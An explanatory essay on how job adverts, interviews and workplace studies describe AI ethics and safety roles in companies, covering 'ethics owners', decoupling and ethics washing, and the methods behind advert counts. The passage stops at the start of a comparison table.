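# What job adverts and workplace studies show about AI ethics and safety work in companies

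## Who does AI ethics and safety work, and how it is studied

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to deal with the harm their systems may do. These ethics and safety staff test models for bias, write internal rules, check products before launch, answer regulators and explain the company's conduct to the public. One person may do one or several of these tasks, and the job title doesn't reliably show which. The researchers Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf looked for the people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley firms. They found some with titles such as responsible AI lead or civil liberties lead, and others who led policy, product or legal teams, according to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an account of a seminar the two gave for the university's AI institute.

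Critics accuse firms of ethics washing, which means displaying a commitment to ethics for the sake of their reputation without changing what they do. Many of the staff who work on AI ethics and safety describe a sincere effort with uncertain results. To judge between these accounts, we need to know what the jobs involve and what happens to a product after someone in one of them raises a concern. The evidence comes from job adverts, interviews with staff, and a small amount of observation inside firms.

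### How the jobs arose

Most technology companies took up AI ethics and safety in about 2018. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, started their review of 161 studies of AI practitioners at that year, and the earliest studies they found date from 2019. The pressure on companies came largely from outside. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, trace the new ethics posts to a series of public crises over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in the errors of facial recognition, and tools for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. Journalists, academics and employees exposed these problems, and some employees demanded the right to refuse projects. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors in a 2018 financial filing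 that AI products could raise ethical problems and hurt its revenues.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how companies responded to the "techlash", the *Financial Times*'s word for that year. The companies published principles, hired social scientists for research and compliance, and had engineers build tools that test a model for fairness or help explain its output. They also wrote blog posts and held webinars about these efforts.

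Unlike colleagues in legal affairs or security, the new staff had no clear regulation to enforce and no settled practice to copy. Early on, much depended on volunteers. Deng and colleagues found that in the older studies, fairness tests typically happened because the press had reported a problem or because one employee cared, and that some began as "water cooler conversations". Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated posts (engineers, designers, ethics specialists, policy analysts) and regular in-house procedures. Deng and colleagues call this shift incomplete. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a stake in the matter, though the review also describes at length what practitioners still lack.

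Official statistics do not yet track AI ethics and safety jobs, so nobody can look up how many people do this work. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, searched O\*NET, the US government's list of 923 occupations, for words such as "ethics", "machine learning" and "privacy". They found data scientists, database architects and information security analysts, but no AI ethics manager. The European equivalent had somewhat closer matches, including data protection officers and corporate social responsibility managers. Existing research mostly covers large firms, since smaller ones can seldom afford such staff and turn to consultants or free guidance.

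### Five labels for overlapping work

*Responsible AI* is the usual corporate name for work on the harms, fairness, transparency and accountability of AI systems. *AI ethics* covers nearly the same ground. Ali and colleagues define computing ethics as principles, standards and processes that aim to prevent harm, and they include privacy, security and sustainability among its values. The word "ethics" is more contested, though. *Too Big a Word*, published by the New York research institute Data & Society, observes that technology firms use it for what they used to see as legal and reputational risk, while outside critics, who in danah boyd's words "want justice", use it to question the firms' business models and power.

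*AI governance* means the rules, reviews and records an organisation uses to decide who may build or use AI, and how. The term refers to a method, whereas "responsible AI" refers to an aim. Even a bank that buys all its AI from other companies may need a lot of governance.

*AI safety* is work to stop AI systems causing serious harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Rismani and Moon list it as its own research community, alongside AI alignment (the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend) and the older academic field of fairness, accountability and transparency. But Deng and colleagues count safety as one part of responsible AI, and they used "red teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its faults) as a search term for it. Firms use the word even more loosely in job adverts.

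*Trust and safety*, finally, is a department that sets and enforces the rules on what users may do with a product. It has traditionally dealt with the conduct of users, while the other four have dealt with the system. In practice they overlap, and some of the responsible AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed belonged to trust and safety teams. If a chatbot helps someone write a convincing scam, a safety researcher will see a model that failed to refuse, a trust and safety analyst will see a user who broke the rules, and a governance manager will ask who approved the launch. All three may be working on the same incident, but someone studying this work who searches for only one of the labels will find only one of them.

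### The study of "ethics owners"

Metcalf and colleagues called these employees "ethics owners", a term later researchers adopted. In corporate speech, someone who owns a project oversees it across departments, usually without sole responsibility for it, and an ethics owner does the same for ethics.

The three researchers interviewed 17 people from well-known companies that each had more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Fifteen led teams or held senior posts that included some responsibility for ethics. The other two were outspoken employees who managed nobody. Most had a strong background in computer science. The researchers also drew on written sources and their own fieldwork, which included meetings of ethics owners. The sample was small and came from one region at a time when the jobs were new, and nearly everyone in it had reason to believe in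 the role. Metcalf had also co-founded a consulting firm, Ethical Resolve, so the team were not complete outsiders to the subject.

One interviewee worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. On a given day she might speak at an industry conference, run a closed workshop for ethics owners, write an academic paper or check her company's products. She had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients. The researchers found it remarkable that she also spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry.

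Nearly all the interviewees said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Metcalf and colleagues nonetheless distinguish ethics owners from press officers, because ethics owners have to bring criticism into the company and turn it into working practices rather than try to deflect it. This fairly describes what the interviewees were trying to do, but the same interviews show that the difference can be small. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

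The companies also had not decided where the job belonged. Legal, policy, research, product design, content moderation and corporate social responsibility all had some claim to it. An ethics owner might report to an executive with an internal role, such as the chief technical officer, or an external one, such as the chief legal counsel. Because they had no settled place, the staff looked for gaps, and "ethics" came to mean whatever the company was not yet doing but was able to do. That left little room for work that would disrupt the existing business.

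Three beliefs common in the industry further limited ethics work. Metcalf and colleagues call them logics because people used them to justify decisions without arguing for the beliefs themselves.

Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, leads people to look for a toolkit or checklist that will settle an ethical question for good. A management consultant told the researchers that an AI system will cause no trouble if the data is good and someone has checked it for fairness. But Moss said at the Stanford seminar that many of the hardest social effects come from products that "work exactly as intended". A checklist for defects will miss those effects and may also leave everyone with the impression that ethics "has been done".

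Meritocracy, in this setting, is the belief that success at engineering shows an ability that carries over to other problems, including ethics. It makes engineers the judges of their own products. Some companies treated them as best placed to say whether a possible harm was realistic, which also left them free to dismiss it. The same belief lets firms dismiss a legislator who gets a technical detail wrong. It also favours remedies aimed at individuals, such as codes of conduct and ethics training, so that when something goes wrong, a person can be blamed while the institution stays the same.

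Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market will recognise and reward the best solutions. For ethics owners, this means a new practice must not hurt profits. A senior research manager said that if staff see a review process as a roadblock without value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried about obeying rules that competitors ignore. Others argued that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a great deal. That argument gets budgets approved, but only for work on harms that are likely to cost the company money.

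In *Ethics Owners*, a longer report for Data & Society, Moss and Metcalf (2020) add a list of more practical tensions. An ethics owner's convictions may differ from the company's. It is easier to argue for a change that limits harm than for one that benefits users. Standard practice depends on whether the firm sells to consumers or to other businesses. The usual metrics do not capture the work. Companies hold data on their users but very little on non-users affected by their products. A judgement that suits one product may not suit the next, yet the industry likes solutions it can apply everywhere. Some colleagues also regard ethics owners as a compliance function or an annoyance.

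The interviews are good evidence that people in these firms reason in terms of the three beliefs. They are weaker evidence that the beliefs determined what happened to any particular product, since a launch date or a missing budget could have the same effect in a company whose staff doubted all three. Ali and colleagues looked for these more concrete obstacles four years later.

### Three kinds of work, and four questions to sort them

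Titles and labels mislead, so it makes more sense to sort the jobs by the work. Staff in the *communications function* explain the firm's conduct to others by writing its published principles, briefing lawmakers and answering journalists. Staff in the *compliance function* meet and enforce rules set by a legislature or by the firm itself. They keep records, assess risks and run release reviews, the formal checks a product must go through before launch. Staff in the *technical function* measure or change the system. They might test a model on different groups of users, or build a mitigation, meaning a change to the system or its use that reduces a harm already identified.

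Four questions help to classify a job: which department it sits in, who uses what it produces, what counts as success, and whether the holder can delay a release. Typical answers to the first three are below.

| | Communications | Compliance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Public affairs, policy, marketing | Legal, risk, trust and safety | Research, engineering |
| Who uses the output | Journalists, customers, lawmakers | Auditors, regulators, managers who need a sign-off | Engineers who build the system |
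| What counts as success | Outsiders understand and trust the firm | The firm follows its rules and can prove it | The system measurably does less harm |

A real job can mix functions, so it may fit a different column in each row. The ethics owner at the business-software company did communications work at conferences and something close to compliance work when she wrote the guideline on clients. A single piece of work can also serve all three functions. An engineer can use a fairness test to repair a model, a lawyer can file the same test as proof of diligence, and a press officer can quote it. The second question is therefore more revealing than the first, because a job is communications work if only the press officer reads the results, even if it involves a lot of statistics.

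The fourth question has no row in the table because it concerns power, and a person's function doesn't determine how much power they have. The product team (the engineers and managers who build a product) usually decides when it ships. Anyone else must either have decision rights, which are the formal power to approve, delay or stop a release, or persuade someone who has them. For example, a head of communications worried about bad press may be able to delay a launch when the engineer who found the fault cannot.

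### Decoupling

A company can employ all these people and still make the products it would have made without them. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) traces organisational sociologists' explanation for this to a 1977 paper by Meyer and Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt the structures and procedures that the world around them regards as rational, because this earns them legitimacy. These procedures often suit the daily work badly, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The formal structure satisfies outsiders, while staff do the work as practical needs dictate.

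Its familiar form is a gap between policy and practice. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school where the principal introduces a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it, so lessons can go on much as before.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a second form, a gap between means and ends, has become more common and does more damage. People carry out the policy, but it has little to do with its intended result. A well-known case is DARE, a drug-prevention programme in American schools, whose lessons took place as planned. Nonprofit Quarterly uses it as one of three examples of public programmes that managers kept funding although evaluations had found that they did not work, or had found no evidence either way. Bromley and Powell connect the rise of this second form with growing demands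 for accountability, which push organisations to bring practice into line with policy. When the link to results is obscure, they say, organisations become more complex internally, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals.

A company might promise a fairness review for every model. If busy teams skip the review, there is a gap between policy and practice. If every team completes it but the models are no fairer as a result, the gap is between means and ends. An advert for a fairness reviewer would read the same in both cases, and in a company where the reviews work. Ali and colleagues think a means-ends gap is likely in AI ethics because its results are hard to measure and because employees are championing a cause that comes from outside the firm.

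Neither gap proves ethics washing, which implies an intention to mislead. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A means-ends gap can also persist for years in a conscientious department without anyone having lied.

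### What adverts, interviews and observation can show

A job advert is a dated public statement of what a firm wants, or wants people to think it wants. It usually gives a title, duties and required qualifications, and researchers can gather adverts from many firms without asking permission. Adverts don't show whether the firm filled the post, what the new employee ended up doing or whether anybody listened to them. Rismani and Moon, who sorted 79 adverts into role types, warned that adverts "may not represent the reality of these roles" and also interviewed 14 practitioners. The way researchers search also affects what they find. Rismani and Moon used terms including "AI ethics lead" and "Responsible AI lead", but found so few relevant adverts on the big job sites that they added others from mailing lists and referrals. Such a search can easily miss someone who does the same work under the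 title of policy analyst or test engineer.

Interviews reveal more about the work itself than adverts do. Staff can explain why a recommendation failed, or that the duty listed first in the advert takes up an hour a month. But they speak from one position in the company, from memory, and often at some risk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four who agreed refused to be recorded. Nobody knows whether the people who were not interviewed had better or worse experiences. The answers also depend on who is asked. One director described his company as well managed and told the researchers that ethical problems "rarely surface" there, although academics had repeatedly criticised it in public for racial bias in its algorithms.

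Observation could show what people do when a concern conflicts with a deadline, including things they would not think to mention in an interview. But it is slow, requires the firm's permission, and covers few firms at a time. An observer may also attend every meeting and still miss a private message in which two executives make the decision. Few studies use observation. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people at work and questions them about it. Even when a study mentions observation, the researchers may not have observed work inside companies. Ali and colleagues, for example, spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, which is a good way to learn how the field presents itself but does not let researchers see a launch decision. The research also has limited geographic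 coverage, since only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

Comparing job adverts with interviews and fieldwork can reveal a gap between policy and practice. A gap between means and ends is harder to detect, because researchers have to find out what happened to the product. Other fields have better records. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac tracked over six years whether large US corporations carried out the share buybacks they had announced. AI companies publish their principles and vacancies but, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, rarely discuss the products they chose not to launch. Cases in which a concern stopped a product are therefore among the hardest to find.

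## The roles and duties that adverts describe

Rismani and Moon collected 94 adverts for responsible AI jobs between March 2020 and March 2022, and analysed 79 of them. Companies had begun hiring AI ethicists before anyone had agreed what the job involved, and the two researchers wanted to give employers and applicants a clearer description of the role. Their results predate ChatGPT, which came out eight months after the period ended, and the European Union's AI Act, a broad law on AI systems adopted in 2024.

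The researchers coded the adverts by hand, reading each one and sorting its contents into categories such as duties, qualifications and skills. Hand-coding is slow, so samples stay small, but a reader can tell an advert for someone who will test models for bias from one that mentions responsible AI only in a paragraph about the company's values. Keyword counts cover far more adverts. CSET's *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that employers now ask for more than 100,000 people a year with expertise in AI ethics and governance, but readers can't tell from that figure what duties those people would have.

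The researchers held 14 interviews with people in such jobs, which let them compare the staff employers asked for with some of the staff employers had.

### Seven occupations

Most of the adverts fell into seven occupations.

| Occupation | Adverts | Main duties | What employers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Develop methods to make AI systems fairer, safer or easier to explain | A research record, programming, machine learning |
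| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Study how AI affects people and how ethical principles apply to it | Research training in the discipline, some familiarity with AI |
| Data scientist | 10 | Prepare data, build models and test them for problems such as bias | Statistics, data analysis, machine learning |
| Engineer | 8 | Build tools and workflows that test systems for bias and safety | Software engineering, machine learning |
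| Manager | 7 | Bring responsible AI into product development, or run a company-wide programme | Business sense, juggling of priorities, work with stakeholders at all levels |
| Director | 4 | Set strategy and lead the adoption of ethical principles across the firm | Leadership, knowledge of AI and its ethics |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpret policies, apply them in the firm and deal with regulators | Knowledge of law and policy, familiarity with AI |

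These groups add up to 71 adverts. Rismani and Moon put seven more under emerging occupations, which makes 78, so one of the 79 is missing from the totals. The interview counts by occupation add up to 15, although only 14 people took part, perhaps because one person had two roles. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings much.

Technical researchers, data scientists and engineers account for 42 of the 79 adverts, or 53%. The share rises to 59% if we exclude the eight adverts that fit none of the seven occupations, and to 63% if we count all eight as technical jobs. In each case, more than half of the adverts sought someone to measure or change the system itself, which is more than the charge of ethics washing would suggest. But adverts are easy to place, and a firm that wanted to look serious might well advertise for a scientist.

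More surprisingly, the two research occupations make up 38 of the 79 adverts, nearly half, in a field whose purpose is to change products. The three technical occupations differ in how directly they change products. A technical researcher might devise a new measure of fairness, a data scientist might apply it to the company's own credit model, and an engineer might build it into the software that every team runs before launch. The researcher can succeed fully by publishing well-received work, even if the credit model never changes.

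The adverts for managers covered two rather different jobs. Product managers had to work responsible AI into the development of a particular product, while programme managers had to set up new practices for the whole organisation. A product manager is likely to know the product's launch date and have some say over it, but a programme manager may write a procedure for many products without knowing when any of them will launch.

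None of the seven occupations is strictly a communications job. Policy analysts come closest because they talk to regulators, but they also interpret rules for colleagues, which is compliance work. Many of the adverts for lawyers, philosophers and social scientists are hard to assign to a function without knowing who would read the results of the work. The duties, qualifications and skills listed also don't show whether the person hired could delay a release.

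### Managers on paper and in post

The adverts and the interviews differ most clearly on managers' education. Adverts for managers favoured technical degrees, but most of the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied non-technical subjects.

This difference has several possible explanations. Employers often describe an ideal candidate and then hire the best person who applies. Some of the managers may never have answered an advert, because they moved from another department or persuaded their employer to create the post. People who entered the field early may also have had different backgrounds from those employers wanted once the job had a name. Or the difference may be due to chance, since there were only seven adverts and a few managers, probably from different companies. Rismani and Moon's two samples can't settle the question, because that would require comparing adverts with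 the people who got those jobs.

Other studies of jobholders differ on their backgrounds. The ethics owners whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had mostly come from computer science. Buckley (2025), in *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation*, found a wider mix in Britain: philosophy, compliance, computer science, law, the social sciences and business management. Buckley was summarising a report by her employer, the trade association techUK. The report drew on a working group of about 40 people from member companies, so it is a reasonable guide to the variety of backgrounds but not to how common each one is.

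The mismatch matters because managers spend their time dealing with people. Their adverts asked for someone who could work with stakeholders at every level, and the interviews showed that these practitioners often have to persuade colleagues to adopt a new way of working. A computer science degree doesn't obviously prepare anyone for that. It may help indirectly, because engineers who think they are the best judges of their products are more likely to listen to another engineer. If that is why employers require the degree, they value it more for the authority it gives than for what it teaches.

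Adverts for engineers, data scientists and technical researchers focus on methods and tools. Only 11 of the 79 adverts are for managers and directors, whose jobs most clearly consist of getting other people to act. Yet a data scientist who finds that a model works badly for older users usually can't delay the launch and has to convince someone who can. Deng and colleagues report that fairness specialists in industry had begun to devise strategies for overcoming obstacles inside their organisations. Technical staff appear to learn this kind of persuasion on the job.

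### What the search left out

The mix of occupations depends on how Rismani and Moon looked for adverts, and three of their choices matter most.

Rismani and Moon's search terms used the vocabulary of ethics, so they missed employers who gave the same work another name. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) gives some idea of how many such jobs exist in one neighbouring profession. The study used software to search 1,143 US adverts for privacy staff and group them by topic. AI-related language appeared in 51% of them, or roughly 580 adverts. It ran through the compliance, legal and governance topics instead of forming its own cluster, which suggests that employers were adding AI governance to existing privacy jobs. Some of those adverts may mention AI only in passing, so at most 580 were for AI governance jobs, but even a fifth of that number would exceed Rismani and Moon's whole sample.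 The adverts that their terms missed were probably less technical, on average, than the ones they found.

The second choice has the opposite effect. Rismani and Moon excluded pure research jobs because they were interested in people who put AI ethics into practice in industry. The many researchers in their sample are therefore those whose adverts promised some contact with practice, and a count of everyone whom companies pay to study AI ethics would include more researchers. The exclusions had a limited effect, however, because only 15 of the 94 adverts were dropped for any reason. The technical share of the full collection would be 61% (57 adverts) if all 15 were technical and 45% (42 adverts) if none were, so "about half" still describes the adverts they collected.

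The third choice was to keep only adverts in English, so the sample can't support any conclusion about China or Japan. It also skews the European data towards multinationals, which are more likely to advertise in English than regional insurers or hospital groups. Large multinationals are also the firms most able to afford research staff, so the sample may overrepresent research roles.

The smallest groups deserve the least weight. There were only four adverts for directors and four for policy analysts, so two more of either kind would have enlarged that group by half. The adverts are much stronger evidence that companies sought both engineers and policy analysts, and described the jobs differently, than that they wanted twice as many engineers.

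### Changes since 2022

The shift towards regular procedures that Deng and colleagues describe extends beyond fairness tests. In studies from before 2022, practitioners who had to make a model's output understandable often improvised, without guidance or support from their organisation. One of those studies interviewed 22 practitioners experienced in explainable AI and found people in many different roles inventing their own methods. Companies have since also drawn more non-technical staff into fairness testing. User experience researchers, who study how people use a product, bring in evidence from users about systems that demean or stereotype them. In Rismani and Moon's sample, data scientists and engineers tested models, so newer adverts might divide this work differently.

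Buckley lists three gaps in the profession: companies lack clear definitions of the roles and where they belong, practitioners lack career paths, and standards for skills and training are underdeveloped. Some people in the field compare it to privacy work 20 years ago. The comparison is hopeful because privacy work became an established profession, but laws that required companies to employ privacy staff helped it do so.

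Some evidence also suggests that the title of ethicist has become less common. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) describes Lisa Talia Moretti, a British academic who had advised businesses as an AI ethicist and found that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff". One person's job search is weak evidence, and it seems to conflict with the rising demand that CSET found. But they could both be right if employers are giving ethics and governance duties to privacy lawyers and data scientists. Demand for the skills could then grow while adverts for ethicists disappear, and a study that searched only for the title would show a collapse.

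### What an AI ethicist should know

In a paper first posted in July 2024, Mariangela Zoe Cocchiaro, Jessica Morley and colleagues asked who deserves to be called an AI ethicist. They argue that AI ethicists should be experts, and they model that expertise on the ethics consultants who advise on difficult cases in hospitals, according to the abstract reproduced in *Who is an AI Ethicist?* (2024), a blog post by Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care.

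A hospital ethics consultant needs to know the arguments, the law and the ward, and to help people who disagree reach a decision they can defend. She can do this without having better values than the family at the bedside, which helps with the old objection that nobody can be an expert on right and wrong in the way a surgeon is an expert on hearts. Cocchiaro and colleagues worked out the skills an AI ethicist needs in a similar way, from the roles the ethicist should have in an organisation. They want AI ethicists to be researchers and educators as well as facilitators.

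The discussion paper that Clark (2024) covers in a blogger's review, *Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists*, draws on a LinkedIn search to count the people in Europe who call themselves AI ethicists, and on job adverts to find the main duties and skills. It lists ten areas of knowledge, including moral theory, AI systems, data law and teaching. An ethicist should be able to read code but need not write it. Another area is the particular organisation that the ethicist advises: its committees, how it makes decisions, who pays for the ethics work, and how that work relates to the legal, risk and development departments. Someone who wants a product changed needs this knowledge at least as much as moral theory, but an outside applicant can hardly have any of it before starting, which may be why it is easy to overlook when studying adverts.

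This list is a proposal about what ethicists should know, not a description of what employers request. Cocchiaro and colleagues also recommend that ethicists be independent, with no conflicts of interest, so that they can criticise and firms can't use them for ethics washing. They suggest that ethicists may need insurance against civil liability. But most advertised jobs are inside the company whose products the ethicist would judge. A salary doesn't make independence impossible, since hospitals employ ethics consultants too, but a hospital seldom has as much money at stake in one consultation as a software company has in a launch.

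Clark objects that a study of advertised roles misses anyone who declared themselves an ethicist or got the title through an internal appointment. The criticism is fair and applies to Rismani and Moon's adverts too, though both studies also looked at people. Clark also complains that the field is full of activists with little technical or legal knowledge, but his only evidence is his own experience.

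Standards bodies have since begun to set out what the job requires. *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft European standard listed by the Dutch standards institute NEN, sorts an ethicist's competences into knowledge, skills and attitudes, and requires a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. The competences include auditing, documentation, ethical reasoning and mediation. An annex relates the draft to other standards, including the international guidelines on whistleblowing, so the drafters seem to have considered that an ethicist's advice might be ignored.

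The British government has its own description of the role for the civil service, Government Digital and Data's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, which it last updated in August 2026. That ethicist assesses how data and AI affect society and advises on ethical problems in products and policies. Both documents describe someone who examines, advises and mediates. The closest matches among Rismani and Moon's seven occupations are the policy analysts and the researchers in law, philosophy and social science. Together they make up 18 of the 79 adverts that companies posted for AI ethics jobs in 2020–2022, or fewer than a quarter.

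### Reading adverts for signs of influence

Deb Donig, a research fellow at the organisation All Tech Is Human, did a much larger review to help applicants tell which of these jobs have any influence. For *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, Donig tracked 847 adverts for "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" jobs in one month on LinkedIn, Indeed and All Tech Is Human's responsible technology job board, and divided them into three types.

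"Compliance translators" connect technical teams with lawyers and make sure systems meet rules such as the EU's AI Act. Donig puts their pay at $120,000 to $180,000. "Technical guardians" write code, test for bias and build safeguards. They earn $140,000 to $220,000 or more, and most workplaces require them to know the programming language Python. The third type, "ethics theater", covers jobs with grand titles that involve policy documents, conferences and dealing with worried outsiders. These jobs pay $85,000 to $120,000, and the people in them may write guidelines that engineers can easily ignore.

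Donig's three types resemble the compliance, technical and communications functions, which is encouraging because she started from different adverts. But readers can check very little of her method. She doesn't report how many adverts belonged to each type, what rules she used to sort them, or which month she studied, and she has not published the adverts. She doesn't say whether she removed duplicates, although employers often post the same job on several sites. She also searched for AI safety jobs, which Rismani and Moon did not set out to find. For these reasons, comparing her 847 adverts in a month with their 94 in two years can't show that the field has grown.

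The third type has a deeper problem, because no advert shows whether engineers will ignore a guideline. Donig partly concedes this, describing the type first as mostly junior posts "dressed up with impressive-sounding titles" and then as jobs that can bring real leadership in one company and very little in another. Pay doesn't separate ethics theater from other ethics jobs well either. Her pay range for it is almost the same as her range for entry-level ethics jobs in general ($85,000 to $110,000), so a low salary may only mean that the post is junior. She gives "Head of Responsible Innovation" as an example of a theatrical title, but lists a vice-president of responsible innovation among the senior posts that pay $180,000 to $250,000 or more.

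She advises caution if an advert presents being the first ethics hire as an attraction, mentions no budget or team, stresses "thought leadership" and external reputation, or places the job under marketing, communications or human resources. Good signs include a reporting line to product or engineering leaders, ethics checks built into product development, existing tools, a dedicated budget, and examples of past product decisions changed on ethical grounds. These signs bear more directly on how much influence the job carries than a list of degrees does, and an applicant can look for them in an advert or ask about them at interview.

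These signs of a company's commitment are still untested. Donig based her account of seriously committed companies partly on white papers in which Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM describe their own approach, which they have an interest in presenting favourably. A first ethics hire with the chief executive's support may achieve more than the tenth member of an established team. To test the signs, a researcher could score a few hundred adverts for them and, a year later, ask the people hired whether their work had changed any product.

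## Counting adverts across the labour market

Rismani and Moon's 79 adverts are enough to describe the work but too few to measure demand for it. To estimate how many employers want ethics and safety staff, and in which industries, researchers use software to search millions of adverts for keywords. Their estimates differ widely. Two counts used the same company's database of American adverts for AI jobs in 2023, but one found ethics and governance skills in about 10% of them, while the other found the language of ethical or responsible AI in less than 0.5%.

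### Four million adverts

The higher figure comes from a CSET study by Lucas Wiese of Purdue University and four colleagues. They used adverts from Lightcast, a labour market data company that collects them from more than 65,000 websites, removes duplicates and tags each advert with skills from a standard list.

The researchers used 72 keywords for AI skills to find 4,457,851 US adverts from 2018 to 2023, then searched those adverts with 30 keywords for ethics and 58 for governance. They built the ethics and governance lists by asking the language model GPT-4 for suggestions, adding terms from earlier studies and revising the result over several rounds of expert review. The ethics terms they considered included fairness, transparency and privacy, and the governance terms included compliance, risk management and oversight. Their contract with Lightcast keeps the final lists secret, so nobody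 else can repeat the search exactly.

The ethics keywords matched 388,107 adverts and the governance keywords matched 367,439. The two sets shared 114,913 adverts, about 30% of either group. Counting the shared adverts once gives a total of 640,633, or 14.4% of all the AI adverts. That is roughly 107,000 a year, in line with CSET's headline figure.

CSET also reports that the share of AI adverts with ethics and governance skills rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 10% in 2023. These percentages probably describe ethics adverts and governance adverts separately. Over the six years, ethics adverts made up 8.7% of the total and governance adverts 8.2%, which both fall within that range, but their combined share was 14.4%, well above it.

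The rise in the share needs careful interpretation because the total number of AI adverts changed a lot. It nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell in 2023 almost to its 2018 level, which the researchers connect with layoffs in the technology sector. Since the totals for 2018 and 2023 were similar, a rise from 6% to 10% means about two-thirds more adverts with these skills. But some of the increase in the share came from the sharp fall in other AI hiring in 2023. Companies short of money may have cut experimental engineering posts before jobs that keep them within the law.

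In 2023, adverts for computer and information research scientists were the most likely to ask for AI ethics skills, with nearly 5% doing so. Computer systems managers, data scientists and database architects came next, and financial specialists were fifth, at just over 2%. For AI governance skills, financial specialists came first, followed by financial risk specialists, computer systems managers, statisticians and data scientists.

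The order of industries is the same for both kinds of skill: finance and insurance, information, manufacturing, and professional, scientific and technical services. Even in these industries the adverts are rare. Their share of all vacancies, including those that have nothing to do with AI, rose from about a quarter of 1% to half of 1% over the period.

Finance's lead fits the idea that regulated industries need more people to govern AI, but it also partly reflects the keywords. Banks asked for compliance and risk management long before they used machine learning, so a bank's advert for a data scientist may match the governance keywords even if the job involves no responsibility for how the bank governs AI.

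### The location quotient

To find out which skills set these jobs apart, CSET used the location quotient (LQ), a measure that usually shows whether an industry is more concentrated in one region than in the country as a whole. Here a group of adverts takes the place of the region:

LQ = (k/n) / (P/N)

In this formula, n is the number of adverts in a group such as AI ethics, and k is how many of them ask for a given skill. N is the number of adverts in the whole labour market, and P is how many of those ask for the same skill.

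Suppose that 15,524 of the 388,107 ethics adverts list policy analysis as a skill, and that 390,000 of 39 million adverts in the whole market do. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the LQ is 4. CSET treats a skill with an LQ above 1 as a core competency, but a high LQ doesn't mean that a skill is common. In this example, 96% of the ethics adverts don't list policy analysis. A skill listed in 60% of ethics adverts and 50% of all adverts would have an LQ of only 1.2.

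The dates in CSET's calculation don't match. The 39 million adverts in the baseline are all from 2023, but the ethics and governance totals that the researchers give for the other half of the formula cover 2018 to 2023. If the researchers did compare six years of adverts with a single year, the score will be distorted for any skill whose popularity changed over that time.

If the share of all adverts mentioning a skill fell steadily from 2% in 2018 to 1% in 2023, and the share of ethics adverts mentioning it was the same each year, its true LQ would be 1 in every year. With equal numbers of ethics adverts each year, the pooled share would be 1.5%. Dividing that by the 2023 share of 1% would give an LQ of 1.5, making an ordinary skill look like a speciality. A skill that rose steadily from 1% to 2% would have an LQ of 0.75 and look neglected. The mismatch probably doesn't matter for a skill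 with a very high LQ, but it could push an LQ near 1 to the wrong side of 1. Calculating the LQ separately for each year would remove the problem.

The baseline is also a problem, because the researchers selected the ethics adverts from AI adverts but compared them with all jobs, including nurses and lorry drivers. Any group of AI adverts will have a high LQ for data science on that comparison. Lightcast's category "Regulation and Legal Compliance" also includes skills such as data ethics and knowledge of privacy law. Adverts selected for words like these are bound to score highly in that category, so the result partly reflects the search terms.

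Comparing the ethics group with the governance group is safer, because dividing one group's LQ by the other's cancels out the baseline and any error in its dates, and both groups passed through the same AI filter. CSET found more demand for scientific, research and technical skills in the ethics adverts, and more for project management in the governance adverts. Of the three functions, the ethics adverts lean towards technical work, while the governance adverts look more like compliance and administration. The governance keywords may account for some of this difference, but they don't obviously explain why the ethics adverts ask for more scientific skills.

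### How the choice of words changes the count

In Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Rise of Responsible AI Jobs* (2025), Guillermo Gallacher and Yusuke Aoki used a much narrower set of search terms. The job site's study looked for phrases such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety", and translations for non-English-speaking countries. Across 22 countries, these phrases appeared in an average of 0.9% of AI adverts in 2025, up from almost none in 2019. The share was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the UK and 1% in the United States.

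Lightcast's own count, in Bittle's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings*, included only adverts that combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". In roughly the first half of 2023, only 0.47% of 113,568 US adverts for AI jobs (about 534) did so, though that was four times the percentage in 2019.

| Count | Adverts searched | Words that qualified an advert | Share |
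|---|---|---|---|
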